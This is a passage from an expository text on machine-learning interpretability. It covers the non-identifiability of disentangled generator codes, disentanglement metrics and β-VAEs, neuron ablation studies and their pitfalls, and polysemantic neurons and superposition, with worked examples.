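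3. Multiply the result by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that has no zero entries. The units are still independent and standard normal.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Only step 3 mixes the units, and no later step reverses the mixing. For example, let two units be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the rotation be 45°. The code (0.50, 0.50) stays the same. Raising only the first unit to 0.84 changes both new units, because the code (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0) in step 2, (0.71, 0.71) in step 3, and finally (0.76, 0.76).

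Suppose a generator $G$ draws images from $z$, and let $f$ be an invertible function for which each factor in $z$ depends on all the factors in $f(z)$. A second generator can draw the same images from $f(z)$ by undoing $f$ and then applying $G$. A method that learns only from images would return the same code for both generators. If each unit of that code matches one factor in $z$, it mixes all the factors in $f(z)$.

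The theorem concerns arbitrary generators, so it doesn't rule out success on particular data. A learning method may have an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to learn some codes rather than others, and this tendency may happen to suit the images.

### Scoring a code against known factors

Researchers test such preferences on artificial images whose true factors they know. One common score is the *mutual information gap* (MIG). For known factors $c_1,\dots,c_K$, it is

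$$\text{MIG} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \frac{I(z_{j_k};c_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k} I(z_j;c_k)}{H(c_k)}$$

where $z_{j_k}$ is the unit with the most information about factor $c_k$. The numerator is that unit's lead over the runner-up, and dividing by the factor's entropy $H(c_k)$ puts the result between 0 and 1. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in the extended study *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, estimate it from 10,000 images by sorting each unit's values into 20 bins. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the true factors, the original toy code scores 1. The rotated code scores 0, because $u_1$ and $u_2$ contain equal amounts of information about each factor.

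A perfect MIG doesn't guarantee that each unit has one meaning. MIG measures whether each factor has a single leading unit, but several factors may share the same one. DCI disentanglement, like the disentanglement score for StyleSpace, instead measures whether each unit is important for predicting only one factor.

Suppose the factors are glasses and grey hair, each present in half the pictures and independent of the other. Three possible codes would score as follows:

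| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for glasses, one for grey hair | 1 | 1 |
| One four-valued unit that records both | 1 | 0 |
| One unit for glasses, two identical units for grey hair | 0.5 | 1 |

The second code is worse than the third for explaining a classifier, because changing its only unit can alter glasses and hair together, whereas each unit of the third code alters at most one attribute. MIG also penalises some reasonable codes. *DAVA* (2023) gives the examples of colour stored as red, green and blue, and orientation stored as a sine and a cosine.

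The scores disagree about real models too. Locatello and colleagues show two models of simple three-dimensional scenes whose units look about equally well separated. The first has the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the second has the higher DCI disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77). *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), which introduced MIG, describes a model that ranks above 75% of the others on an older score but above only 26% on MIG. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), one type of VAE has the best DCI score on the three-dimensional scenes and another has the best MIG. Calling a generator "disentangled" therefore means little without naming the score.

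### The β-VAE and the random seed

The best-known attempt to encourage separate units is the *β-VAE*, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. It multiplies the penalty in the evidence lower bound by a number $\beta$, usually greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

With $\beta=4$, the penalty of 3.8 in the earlier example becomes 15.2. The larger penalty limits how much information the code holds and pushes the codes of the whole dataset towards the prior, in which the units are independent. This makes images blurrier, and small details such as lesions may disappear. Later variants penalise only the dependence between units, because limiting the information in the code isn't itself the goal.

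Locatello and colleagues compared six methods of this family. They trained 14,400 models, using each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of eight image datasets. The seed sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. They attribute the rest to the seed. The results varied widely between datasets. Method and strength explained 89% of the variance in MIG on photographs of toys, but only 29% on simple shapes with noisy backgrounds.

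A lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. Reconstruction error, the evidence lower bound and other measures that need no labels were of little use for recognising the lucky runs. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing a method and penalty strength by their score on one dataset and applying them to another. The choice did at least as well as a random one in 59.6% of trials, but in only 52.7% when the second dataset was also scored with a different metric.

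The penalties mostly worked on codes sampled from the encoder's distributions, whose units were nearly uncorrelated. But people usually use the mean $\mu$ as an image's code, and for the β-VAE the units of $\mu$ became *more* correlated as the penalty grew. Training with such a penalty therefore doesn't guarantee uncorrelated units in the codes that an experimenter edits.

Nearly all the datasets were artificial, with a few independent factors. In real photographs the factors depend on one another, so there is little reason to expect more reliable results from photographs.

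### Why VAEs have preferred axes at all

VAEs often give separate units to separate factors, which would rarely happen if training had no preference among rotations. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace this preference to a shortcut in the encoder.

If an encoder can return any normal distribution, including one in which the uncertainty about two units is correlated, then rotating the code and adjusting the decoder to match leaves the evidence lower bound unchanged. A standard VAE's encoder instead returns one standard deviation per unit and no correlations, mainly because this is easier to compute. Rotating the code may then produce correlations that the encoder can't represent.

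Their worked example has a linear decoder with two units, $a$ and $b$. The encoder adds noise to each, and the expected squared error that the noise causes in the image is

$$50\sigma_a^2 + 3\sigma_b^2$$

Here $a$ affects the image much more than $b$. Making a standard deviation smaller increases the penalty, so the encoder has limited precision to divide between the units. The example represents this limit by fixing the product $\sigma_a\sigma_b$. The lowest error is $2\sqrt{50\cdot 3} \approx 24.5$ times that product, reached by giving more precision to $a$. After a 45° rotation, the coefficients are 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest error rises to 52.4 times the product. The rotated units affect the image by similar amounts, so the encoder can no longer save precision on an unimportant one.

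Rolínek and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the training problem, the best codes have units that move the image in perpendicular directions near each data point. For a linear decoder, these are the directions found by principal component analysis. Their experiments on small images of simple shapes are consistent with this. A β-VAE averaged 0.33 on a version of the MIG disentanglement score, but only 0.12 when the encoder could return correlations between units, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder.

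This preference wouldn't help with the toy example, where both units affect the image equally. Every rotation has the same error, so training the VAE doesn't favor $z_1$ and $z_2$ over $u_1$ and $u_2$. The preference also doesn't depend on the classifier. Suppose $x_1$ varies three times as much as $x_2$ and a classifier responds only to their sum. The VAE will reliably assign one unit to $x_1$ and one to $x_2$, and both will affect the classifier's output, although the classifier uses a single cue.

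Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, shows that a generator with independent units is disentangled, in a statistical sense that the paper defines, exactly when two conditions hold:

- At every point, different units move the image in perpendicular directions.
- How strongly one unit moves the image doesn't depend on the values of the others.

A standard VAE encourages these conditions only on average, and only around codes that the encoder produces, which may explain why it is unreliable. Raising $\beta$ widens the encoder's distributions, so training encourages the conditions over more of the latent space. Allen also started training with $\beta=1$ and gradually reduced it to 0.001, which gave sharp images and well-separated units on simple shapes.

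In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) isolated the encoder's role by replacing the β-VAE's encoder distribution with a more flexible one and keeping the independent prior. Averaged over ten seeds, DCI disentanglement on three-dimensional scenes fell from 0.53 to 0.18. Independence between units is therefore not enough to explain the VAE's success.

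### What makes the units unique

A model is *identifiable* if the data determine its units up to harmless changes, such as reordering them or rescaling each one separately. Images alone can't determine the units of an arbitrary generator this way, so identifiability requires either more information about the images or an assumption about how the factors produce them.

**Labels** are the most direct kind of information. A label for $x_1$ excludes the rotated code because neither $u_1$ nor $u_2$ alone predicts $x_1$ perfectly. However, someone must name the factor and label enough images, and the unit may still carry information beyond the named factor, as happens in concept leakage.

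**Paired images** can help identify the units without naming the factors. Take two toy images, $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, that are known to share one factor. One unit stays the same in the original code, but both change in the rotated code, so the pair is evidence against the rotation. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) summarises the general result that the units are identifiable, up to a separate rescaling of each, if the images in each pair share some of their factors. The pairs must also vary in which factors they share, because two factors that always change together can't be distinguished.

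**Auxiliary variables**, such as the time at which a camera took each picture, help distinguish the original units from rotated ones if the distribution of the factors depends on them. Suppose that in the evening the variance of $x_1$ is 4 and that of $x_2$ is still 1. The original units remain independent, but $u_1$ and $u_2$ have a correlation of 0.6, so a method that requires independent units at every time of day can reject the rotated code. If both variances changed equally in the evening, the rotation would remain undetectable.

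**Interventions** on the real factors are also informative. These happen while someone collects the images, for example when an engineer moves one joint of a robot, and are different from setting a unit in a trained generator. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, list what the existing results closest to their setting require to recover every factor separately:

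- Each intervention changes one factor only and cuts it off from its usual causes.
- Each factor undergoes two interventions that differ enough from each other.
- The images within each condition are independent samples, and the number of factors is known.

A weaker intervention changes how a factor responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. The recovered unit may then still mix the factor with those causes, according to results reviewed in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026). In a dataset of faces, for example, a unit for grey hair might also encode age.

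Acartürk and colleagues prove that when interventions change several unknown factors at once, the affected factors can be recovered as a block, separate from all the others, under two conditions. The block must contain all the direct causes of its members, and the interventions must together change the distribution in as many independent ways as the block has factors. Inside the block, the units can still be any invertible mixture of its factors.

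The strongest recent result for images without any of this information comes from Simon and colleagues. They assume that different factors move the image in perpendicular directions everywhere, along with a technical condition that rules out effects belonging only to combinations of factors. The units are then identifiable, up to order and separate rescaling, in either of two cases:

- The factors are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed.
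- The factors may depend on one another, but every combination of their values is possible.

The toy example falls outside the first case because both its factors are normally distributed. The second case is more relevant to photographs because it allows grey hair and age to be correlated, as long as young people with grey hair can occur.

To test the theorem, they trained 720 flow models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Ordinary flows fitted the data but failed to recover the factors. Flows penalized for non-perpendicular directions often came close to full recovery, even when the factors were dependent. But the artificial data was built to satisfy the assumption, so the experiment doesn't show how often real images satisfy it.

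This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge. The theorem covers arbitrary generators, and they consider only generators with a special geometry. That geometry seems doubtful for some attributes one would want to separate. Grey hair and brighter lighting both lighten many of the same pixels, so their effects on the image overlap and are unlikely to be perpendicular. *From Core to Detail* (2026) recommends enforcing the geometry only as a soft constraint, because of a trade-off with generative accuracy.

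Even if every training run gives the same units, those units may not match the factors a person wants. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement between training runs from agreement with the factors that produced the data. It proves that, under a mild condition on the model, repeated runs give nearly the same code up to rotation, and that independent component analysis, which looks for the most independent directions, can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Matching the true factors requires a further assumption about the data. If ten retrained generators all have the same unit, the unit isn't an accident of the seed, but it could still combine wrinkles with hair colour in all ten.

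### Which conclusions survive a rotation?

A unit's effect on a prediction depends on both the classifier and the generator. With one generator, raising $u_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the probability to 0.80, but another equally good generator has no such unit. The classifier's response to a particular image is the same whichever generator produced it.

Separating the units that affect the classifier from those that don't is a weaker aim than naming each unit, and it survives more rotations. Consider four independent standard normal units, the image $x=(z_1,z_2,z_3,z_4)$ and a classifier that returns $\text{sigmoid}(2x_1)\cdot\text{sigmoid}(2x_2)$. The first two units matter and the last two don't. A 45° rotation of two units has these consequences:

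| Units rotated together | Units that affect the output afterwards | Are relevant and irrelevant factors still separate? |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ and $z_2$ | Both new units | Yes |
| $z_3$ and $z_4$ | $z_1$ and $z_2$, as before | Yes |
| $z_1$ and $z_3$ | $z_2$ and both new units | No |

The first rotation changes what the individual units seem to do. Before it, raising either $z_1$ or $z_2$ from 0 to 1, with the other at 0, raised the output from 0.25 to 0.44. After it, one new unit raises the output to 0.65 and the other lowers it to 0.16. Someone who named the units by their effects would therefore describe the classifier very differently after the rotation. But the two units together still determine the output, and changing $z_3$ or $z_4$ still has no effect.

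The last rotation destroys the separation, and only the classifier gives a reason to avoid it, since the images alone do not. In the two-unit example, a method that rewards one chosen unit for its influence selects $z_1$ (0.23 nats) over $u_1$ (0.10 nats). The influence term of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues separates the causal units $\alpha$, as a group, from the non-causal units $\beta$ in the same way. The outcome is similar to the block result for interventions, but here the extra information comes from the classifier's output.

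The pictures can show irrelevant changes even when the factors are independent and the separation is perfect, as in the earlier example of age and grey hair. Suppose we alter the four-unit generator to rotate the pair $(z_3,z_4)$ by 90° times the value of $z_1$ before drawing the image. Rotation doesn't change the pair's distribution, so the images are as probable as before, and $z_3$ and $z_4$ still don't affect the classifier. But raising $z_1$ from 0 to 1 now also changes $(x_3,x_4)$, for example from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. If $x_3$ and $x_4$ were the slant and thickness of a pen stroke, a viewer would see both change along with the prediction, although the classifier ignores them.

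## What does switching off a neuron prove?

The rotated generators produce the same images but lead to different explanations of the same classifier. *Ablation* uses only the classifier, so it doesn't depend on the choice of generator. It fixes one of the classifier's neurons at a constant value and measures how much worse the classifier performs. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), the computer scientist Allen Newell introduced the term for technical systems, where it means removing a component to learn what it contributes.

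A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on images from outside its training set and record the accuracy.
2. Fix the chosen neuron at one value for every image. In a convolutional network, the "neuron" is usually a whole channel, so fix it at every position in the picture.
3. Recompute the later layers, without retraining anything.
4. Record the accuracy again. The fall is the neuron's measured importance.

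To switch off a neuron, the experimenter replaces its activation with a chosen value. *Zero ablation* uses 0, *mean ablation* uses the neuron's average over many images, and *resample ablation* uses its value on another image drawn at random. The experimenter also decides whether to remove one neuron or many, and whether to measure accuracy overall or for each class. Differences in these choices explain much of the dispute about single neurons.

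### Do selective neurons matter more?

Researchers often describe a neuron by the class that excites it most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether neurons with a strong preference for one class matter more to the network. They measured *class selectivity* as

$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

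where $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's mean activation for its strongest class and $\mu_{rest}$ is its mean activation for all the others. A neuron that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. One that responds only to dogs scores 1.

The study set single neurons to zero in three networks and measured the effect on the test loss. In a small network for MNIST digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this relationship came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, selective neurons again mattered no more than unselective ones. The selectivity index gives a low score to a neuron with a little information about every class, but using mutual information as the measure gave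 similar results.

Morcos and colleagues also removed growing sets of neurons in random order. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images withstood these removals better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons, or searching for the images that excite them most, "may be misleading". They acknowledged that they had not tested selectivity for features such as fur or curves.

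### Damage to a single class

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one class. With 365 equally common classes, a fall of 50 percentage points in one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the loss of accuracy in each class. They used the networks AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

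One AlexNet neuron responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

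Zhou and colleagues agree with Morcos and colleagues about overall accuracy, which fell slightly less when more selective neurons were switched off. But switching off a more selective neuron did more damage to the class it affected most. A simple model could also predict the worst-hit class from a neuron's selectivity for each class. It was right for 38% of the neurons in networks it had not been fitted to, far above chance with 365 classes.

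The worst of 365 results will look bad even if a neuron's effects are small and scattered, so this measure needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and reversed the rotation. Removing these random directions damaged the worst-hit class less than removing single neurons. So this classifier's neurons, unlike the toy generator's units, are not interchangeable with rotated mixtures of themselves.

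### Removing groups of neurons

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, David Bau and colleagues first matched neurons to visual concepts. They compared the image regions where a neuron's activation was in its top 1% with the regions that a segmentation program had labelled with each concept. The score is the area of overlap divided by the area that either set covers. The network's training data had no "aeroplane" label, and the best aeroplane neuron scored only 9.0%, but a threshold on its peak activation distinguished aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

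For each class of scene, they then ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much damage removing each one alone caused. They ranked the neurons on training images and tested groups of them on other images. The table shows the results for "ski resort". The first accuracy is for telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

| Neurons removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
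|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four neurons lowered the ski resort figure to 64.0%. The pattern held across the 365 classes. On average, removing the top 20 neurons lowered the figure to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

Bau and colleagues selected the four neurons that most reduced the classifier's accuracy on ski resorts when switched off. They then found that these neurons responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The experiment shows that the classifier relies mostly on a few neurons for this decision, but it is weaker evidence that the snow neuron matters because it detects snow.

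With generators, they did select units by concept. In a GAN that draws churches, they switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 images, while the buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units also produce trees. Switching on 20 door units at various positions easily added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to the sky or a tree. The effect of the units therefore depends on the network's other activations.

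### Two neurons that do the same job

Suppose two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both equal 1 when a picture contains a dog and 0 when it doesn't. The network's logit for "dog" is $8(h_1+h_2)-4$, and half the pictures contain dogs.

| Neurons removed (set to 0) | Logit for a dog picture | Probability of "dog" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | over 0.99 | 100% |
| $h_1$ | 4 | 0.98 | 100% |
| $h_2$ | 4 | 0.98 | 100% |
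| Both | −4 | 0.02 | 50% |

If a network needs only one of two neurons to recognise dogs, removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though the network can't recognise dogs without at least one of them. Measuring accuracy per class doesn't help, because accuracy on dogs also stays at 100% until both neurons are removed. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a similar effect in transformers trained on a sorting task, where accuracy changed by an average of 3.1% when one of a set of components was removed and fell by 43.8% when all of them were.

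One remedy is the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing credit, which *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies to neurons. The method starts with all the neurons removed, restores them one at a time, and averages how much each one adds over every possible order. In the dog example, whichever neuron is restored first adds 50 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 25. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies the same idea to an image generator, using the generated faces themselves instead of an accuracy score.

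This corrects the misleading zeros but doesn't reveal the redundancy. If each neuron instead recognised a different half of the dogs, each would still get 25 points, but removing either one would now lower accuracy to 75%. Telling the two cases apart requires the separate result for each combination of neurons. Two neurons have only four combinations, but the layer that Bau and colleagues studied has $2^{512}$.

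Recent work on vision networks mostly removes or keeps whole groups:

- *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces connected neurons that respond to related features. Removing such a circuit from vision transformers cost 33.85 points of accuracy, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random nodes.
- *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) protects the most influential neurons in each layer and masks others at random. Protecting five per layer worked best, and protecting more made performance worse.
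- *NeurFlow* (2025) groups neurons that share visual concepts and treats the group as the unit of explanation.
- AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, train a model so that units with similar responses lie side by side on a simulated sheet of cortex. Driving or suppressing a whole cluster selectively biased or impaired the model's perception.

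Switching off a group of neurons together doesn't show how much each one contributes. A group of 20 might contain four neurons that matter and 16 that don't, or five sets of four that could each perform the group's function alone.

### When the replacement value does the damage

Ablation can miss a useful neuron when other neurons are redundant with it, and it can also overrate a neuron that carries no information. Suppose a neuron $h$ equals 5 on every image, so it carries no information about the image, and the next layer has learned to subtract that constant, making the logit $2x + h - 5$. For an image with $x=1$, the logit is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Setting $h$ to zero lowers the logit to −3 and the probability to 0.05, so zero ablation would rank this neuron as very important. Setting $h$ to its mean, which is 5, leaves the logit unchanged.

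Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a group of 12 neurons like this in a language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the group's activations with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. Those activations hardly varied, typically by 0.12 around a size of 2.53. The comparison with random neurons alone would not have shown this.

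Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean isn't always safer than setting it to zero. A neuron that equals 0 on half of the images and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5, a value it never takes on those images. Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in their CIFAR-10 networks, so they used zeros throughout. Zeros may have done less damage because many neurons in such networks often output zero anyway.

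Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two sources of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of what the neuron conveyed about the image. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make one image look like another to the later layers, or may clash with the remaining activations in a way that never happened in training. They propose using the constant that does the least damage:

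$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x;\,a),\ M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the network's normal output, $M(x;a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. Fixing the component at any constant deletes everything it conveyed about $x$, so if zero does more damage than $a^*$, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

The excess can be large. Li and Janson tested the attention heads and larger blocks of a small language model, GPT-2, on one grammatical task. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. Single neurons in image classifiers may behave differently, but these figures are a good reason to try more than one replacement value. The best constant still doesn't solve the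 problem of redundancy, because each of the two dog neurons would score zero.

Switching neurons on raises the same concern. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) studied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 224 channels and picked the eight channels most selective for each class. On images the network had classified correctly, setting these channels to zero lowered accuracy from 100% to 61.7%, while zeroing eight random channels lowered it by only 3.6 points. The researchers also multiplied the activations of a class's chosen channels by 30, 50 or 70 on images of other classes. This changed the label to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random channels.

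They treat the first test as evidence that the channels are necessary and the second as evidence that they are sufficient. The first is more convincing. Activations 30 times their usual size are probably far larger than any a photograph produces, so the second test shows how the network's output can be changed, but not necessarily how the network recognises a real dog.

### Training networks without selective neurons

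The later layers of a network learned to work with the neuron in place, so removing it shows what this network relies on now. Even a perfect ablation can't show whether a network needs selective neurons, because training might have produced an equally good network without them.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training objective to

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\overline{\text{SI}}$$

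where $\overline{\text{SI}}$ is the average class selectivity of the neurons, leaving out the output layer. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting. These are the main results of penalising it:

| Network and images | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.22 | 51.57% → 53.60% |
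| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | About 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | About 1% lower |

Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding class selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest setting they tried, and to about 25% at the largest. They conclude that class selectivity in single neurons is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

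A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the training had done more than move selectivity into combinations. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so the networks still had strongly class-selective combinations near the output, even if no single neuron was strongly selective.

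Class selectivity also differs from selectivity for a visual feature. A neuron that responded equally to the four furry animals in CIFAR-10 (cats, deer, dogs and horses) and to nothing else would be a perfect fur detector, but its index would be only 0.5. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether networks need neurons that detect fur, snow or beds.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

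Leavitt and Morcos think that research on single neurons has relied too much on intuition. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they sharpen a claim in stages, starting with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function". No result could contradict this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable, but they could exist without doing anything useful. The prediction that removing them lowers accuracy is better, because it concerns cause and effect.

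The strongest version predicts that removing a neuron selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neuron is. It also considers a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons. In that case, removing a curve-selective combination should lower accuracy more than removing any single neuron. The rotation test of Zhou and colleagues comes close to this comparison, but it used random directions rather than ones chosen for their selectivity.

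Even in this version, the prediction will fail if two neurons both detect curves and either is enough. Removing one will do no damage, although the network uses both. The hypothesis also includes the claim that selectivity is "necessary to maximize test accuracy", which Leavitt and Morcos say ablation can't establish. Ablation can only test whether the trained network depends on the neurons it has.

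### Necessary, sufficient or neither

In the dog example, each neuron is sufficient for the decision and neither is necessary. If the network answered "dog" only when both neurons were active, each would be necessary and neither would be sufficient. Removing neurons tests whether they are necessary, and keeping only those neurons tests whether they are sufficient. By that standard, the main results support these conclusions:

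| Result | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing selective neurons does no more damage than removing others (Morcos and colleagues) | Selectivity is a poor guide to which neurons overall accuracy depends on | Not tested |
| Removing the bed neuron (Zhou and colleagues) | Yes, for part of the accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels | Not tested |
| Removing or keeping 20 neurons for "ski resort" (Bau and colleagues) | Yes, as a group | Nearly, with all the earlier layers intact |
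| Switching off tree units, switching on door units (Bau and colleagues) | For about half of the tree area | For doors, only in suitable places |
| Training with selectivity penalised or rewarded (Leavitt and Morcos) | High class selectivity is not | High class selectivity is not |

The last row describes a property that training may or may not produce, while the other rows describe networks that already exist. The rows are consistent because a network can depend heavily on its bed neuron even if training could have produced an equally accurate network without a bed neuron.

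## Does a single neuron have a single meaning?

Switching off the bed neuron most impaired the classifier's recognition of bedrooms and youth hostels, which both contain beds. Other neurons respond to pictures that seem to have nothing in common, so no single word describes these neurons, even if the classifier depends on them.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found both neurons with a single meaning and neurons with several in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels are among the best understood, and each is tuned to a different angle. Images synthesised to excite one of these neurons contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite it most. The neuron responds to artificial curves near its preferred angle but only weakly to straight lines. As a photograph is rotated, the neuron's response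 weakens while the response of the neuron for the next angle grows. Its strong incoming weights are arranged in a curve, and the later neurons that use its output detect shapes such as circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues also set all the weights by hand according to this explanation and got much the same behaviour. They acknowledge that this evidence doesn't rule out a rare second trigger.

Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Synthesised images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting a subtle shape that all three share. Olah and colleagues point out that such *polysemantic* neurons make a network much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

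### Five features in two neurons

The best-known explanation of why a neuron can have several meanings is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which are fixed patterns of activation across a layer. Overlap causes errors when several features occur together, but most features are absent from most pictures, so the errors may be rare enough to tolerate.

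Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in very small networks that compress a list of features $x$ into fewer hidden units $h$ and then try to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

A network using ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, was trained to represent five features with two hidden units. Its solution depended on how often the features occurred. When they were nearly always present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

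Suppose the five features are the ones below. Each row gives the values of the two hidden units when only that feature is present:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Car front | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Flower | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Boat | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Tree | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To recover a feature, the network multiplies the current values by that feature's row, adds the two products, and subtracts 0.31. ReLU then sets any negative score to zero. For a picture with only a cat face, "cat face" scores 0.69 and every other feature ends up at zero. But if the picture contains a cat face and a flower, the units hold 0.19 and 0.59. "Cat face" and "flower" then both score zero, and "car front" scores 0.31 although there is no car. If each feature appears independently in 10% of pictures, only 8% of pictures contain two or more features, but if each appears in half, 81%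 do, which makes the scheme useless.

Unit 1 is positive for cat faces, car fronts and trees, which looks like polysemanticity. But the hidden units in this toy model have no activation function, so we could rotate the whole pentagon, as with the rotated latent codes, without changing the output. Elhage and colleagues argue that asking what a single neuron means only makes sense if something about the network makes its axes special, as a ReLU applied to each neuron separately does. They say it is "very unclear" how far their toy results generalise to real networks.

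Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, the features may not line up with individual neurons. For example, if cat faces set two neurons to (1, 1) and car fronts set them to (1, −1), the first neuron responds to both. This is not superposition, because there are as many neurons as features and the two features' directions are perpendicular.

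### Descriptions that depend on the pictures

A neuron can also seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complicated. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that this was often true of neurons in BERT, a language model. The apparent concept depended on which data set they searched for examples, so they distinguish directions that represent a concept within one data set from directions that represent it across all data sets.

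The same could easily happen with images. Suppose a neuron responds to both snow and white fur. Someone who looks for its strongest responses in holiday photographs will call it a snow detector, and someone who uses pictures of pets will call it a fur detector. Both will see consistent examples, so neither will have any reason to suspect the other meaning.

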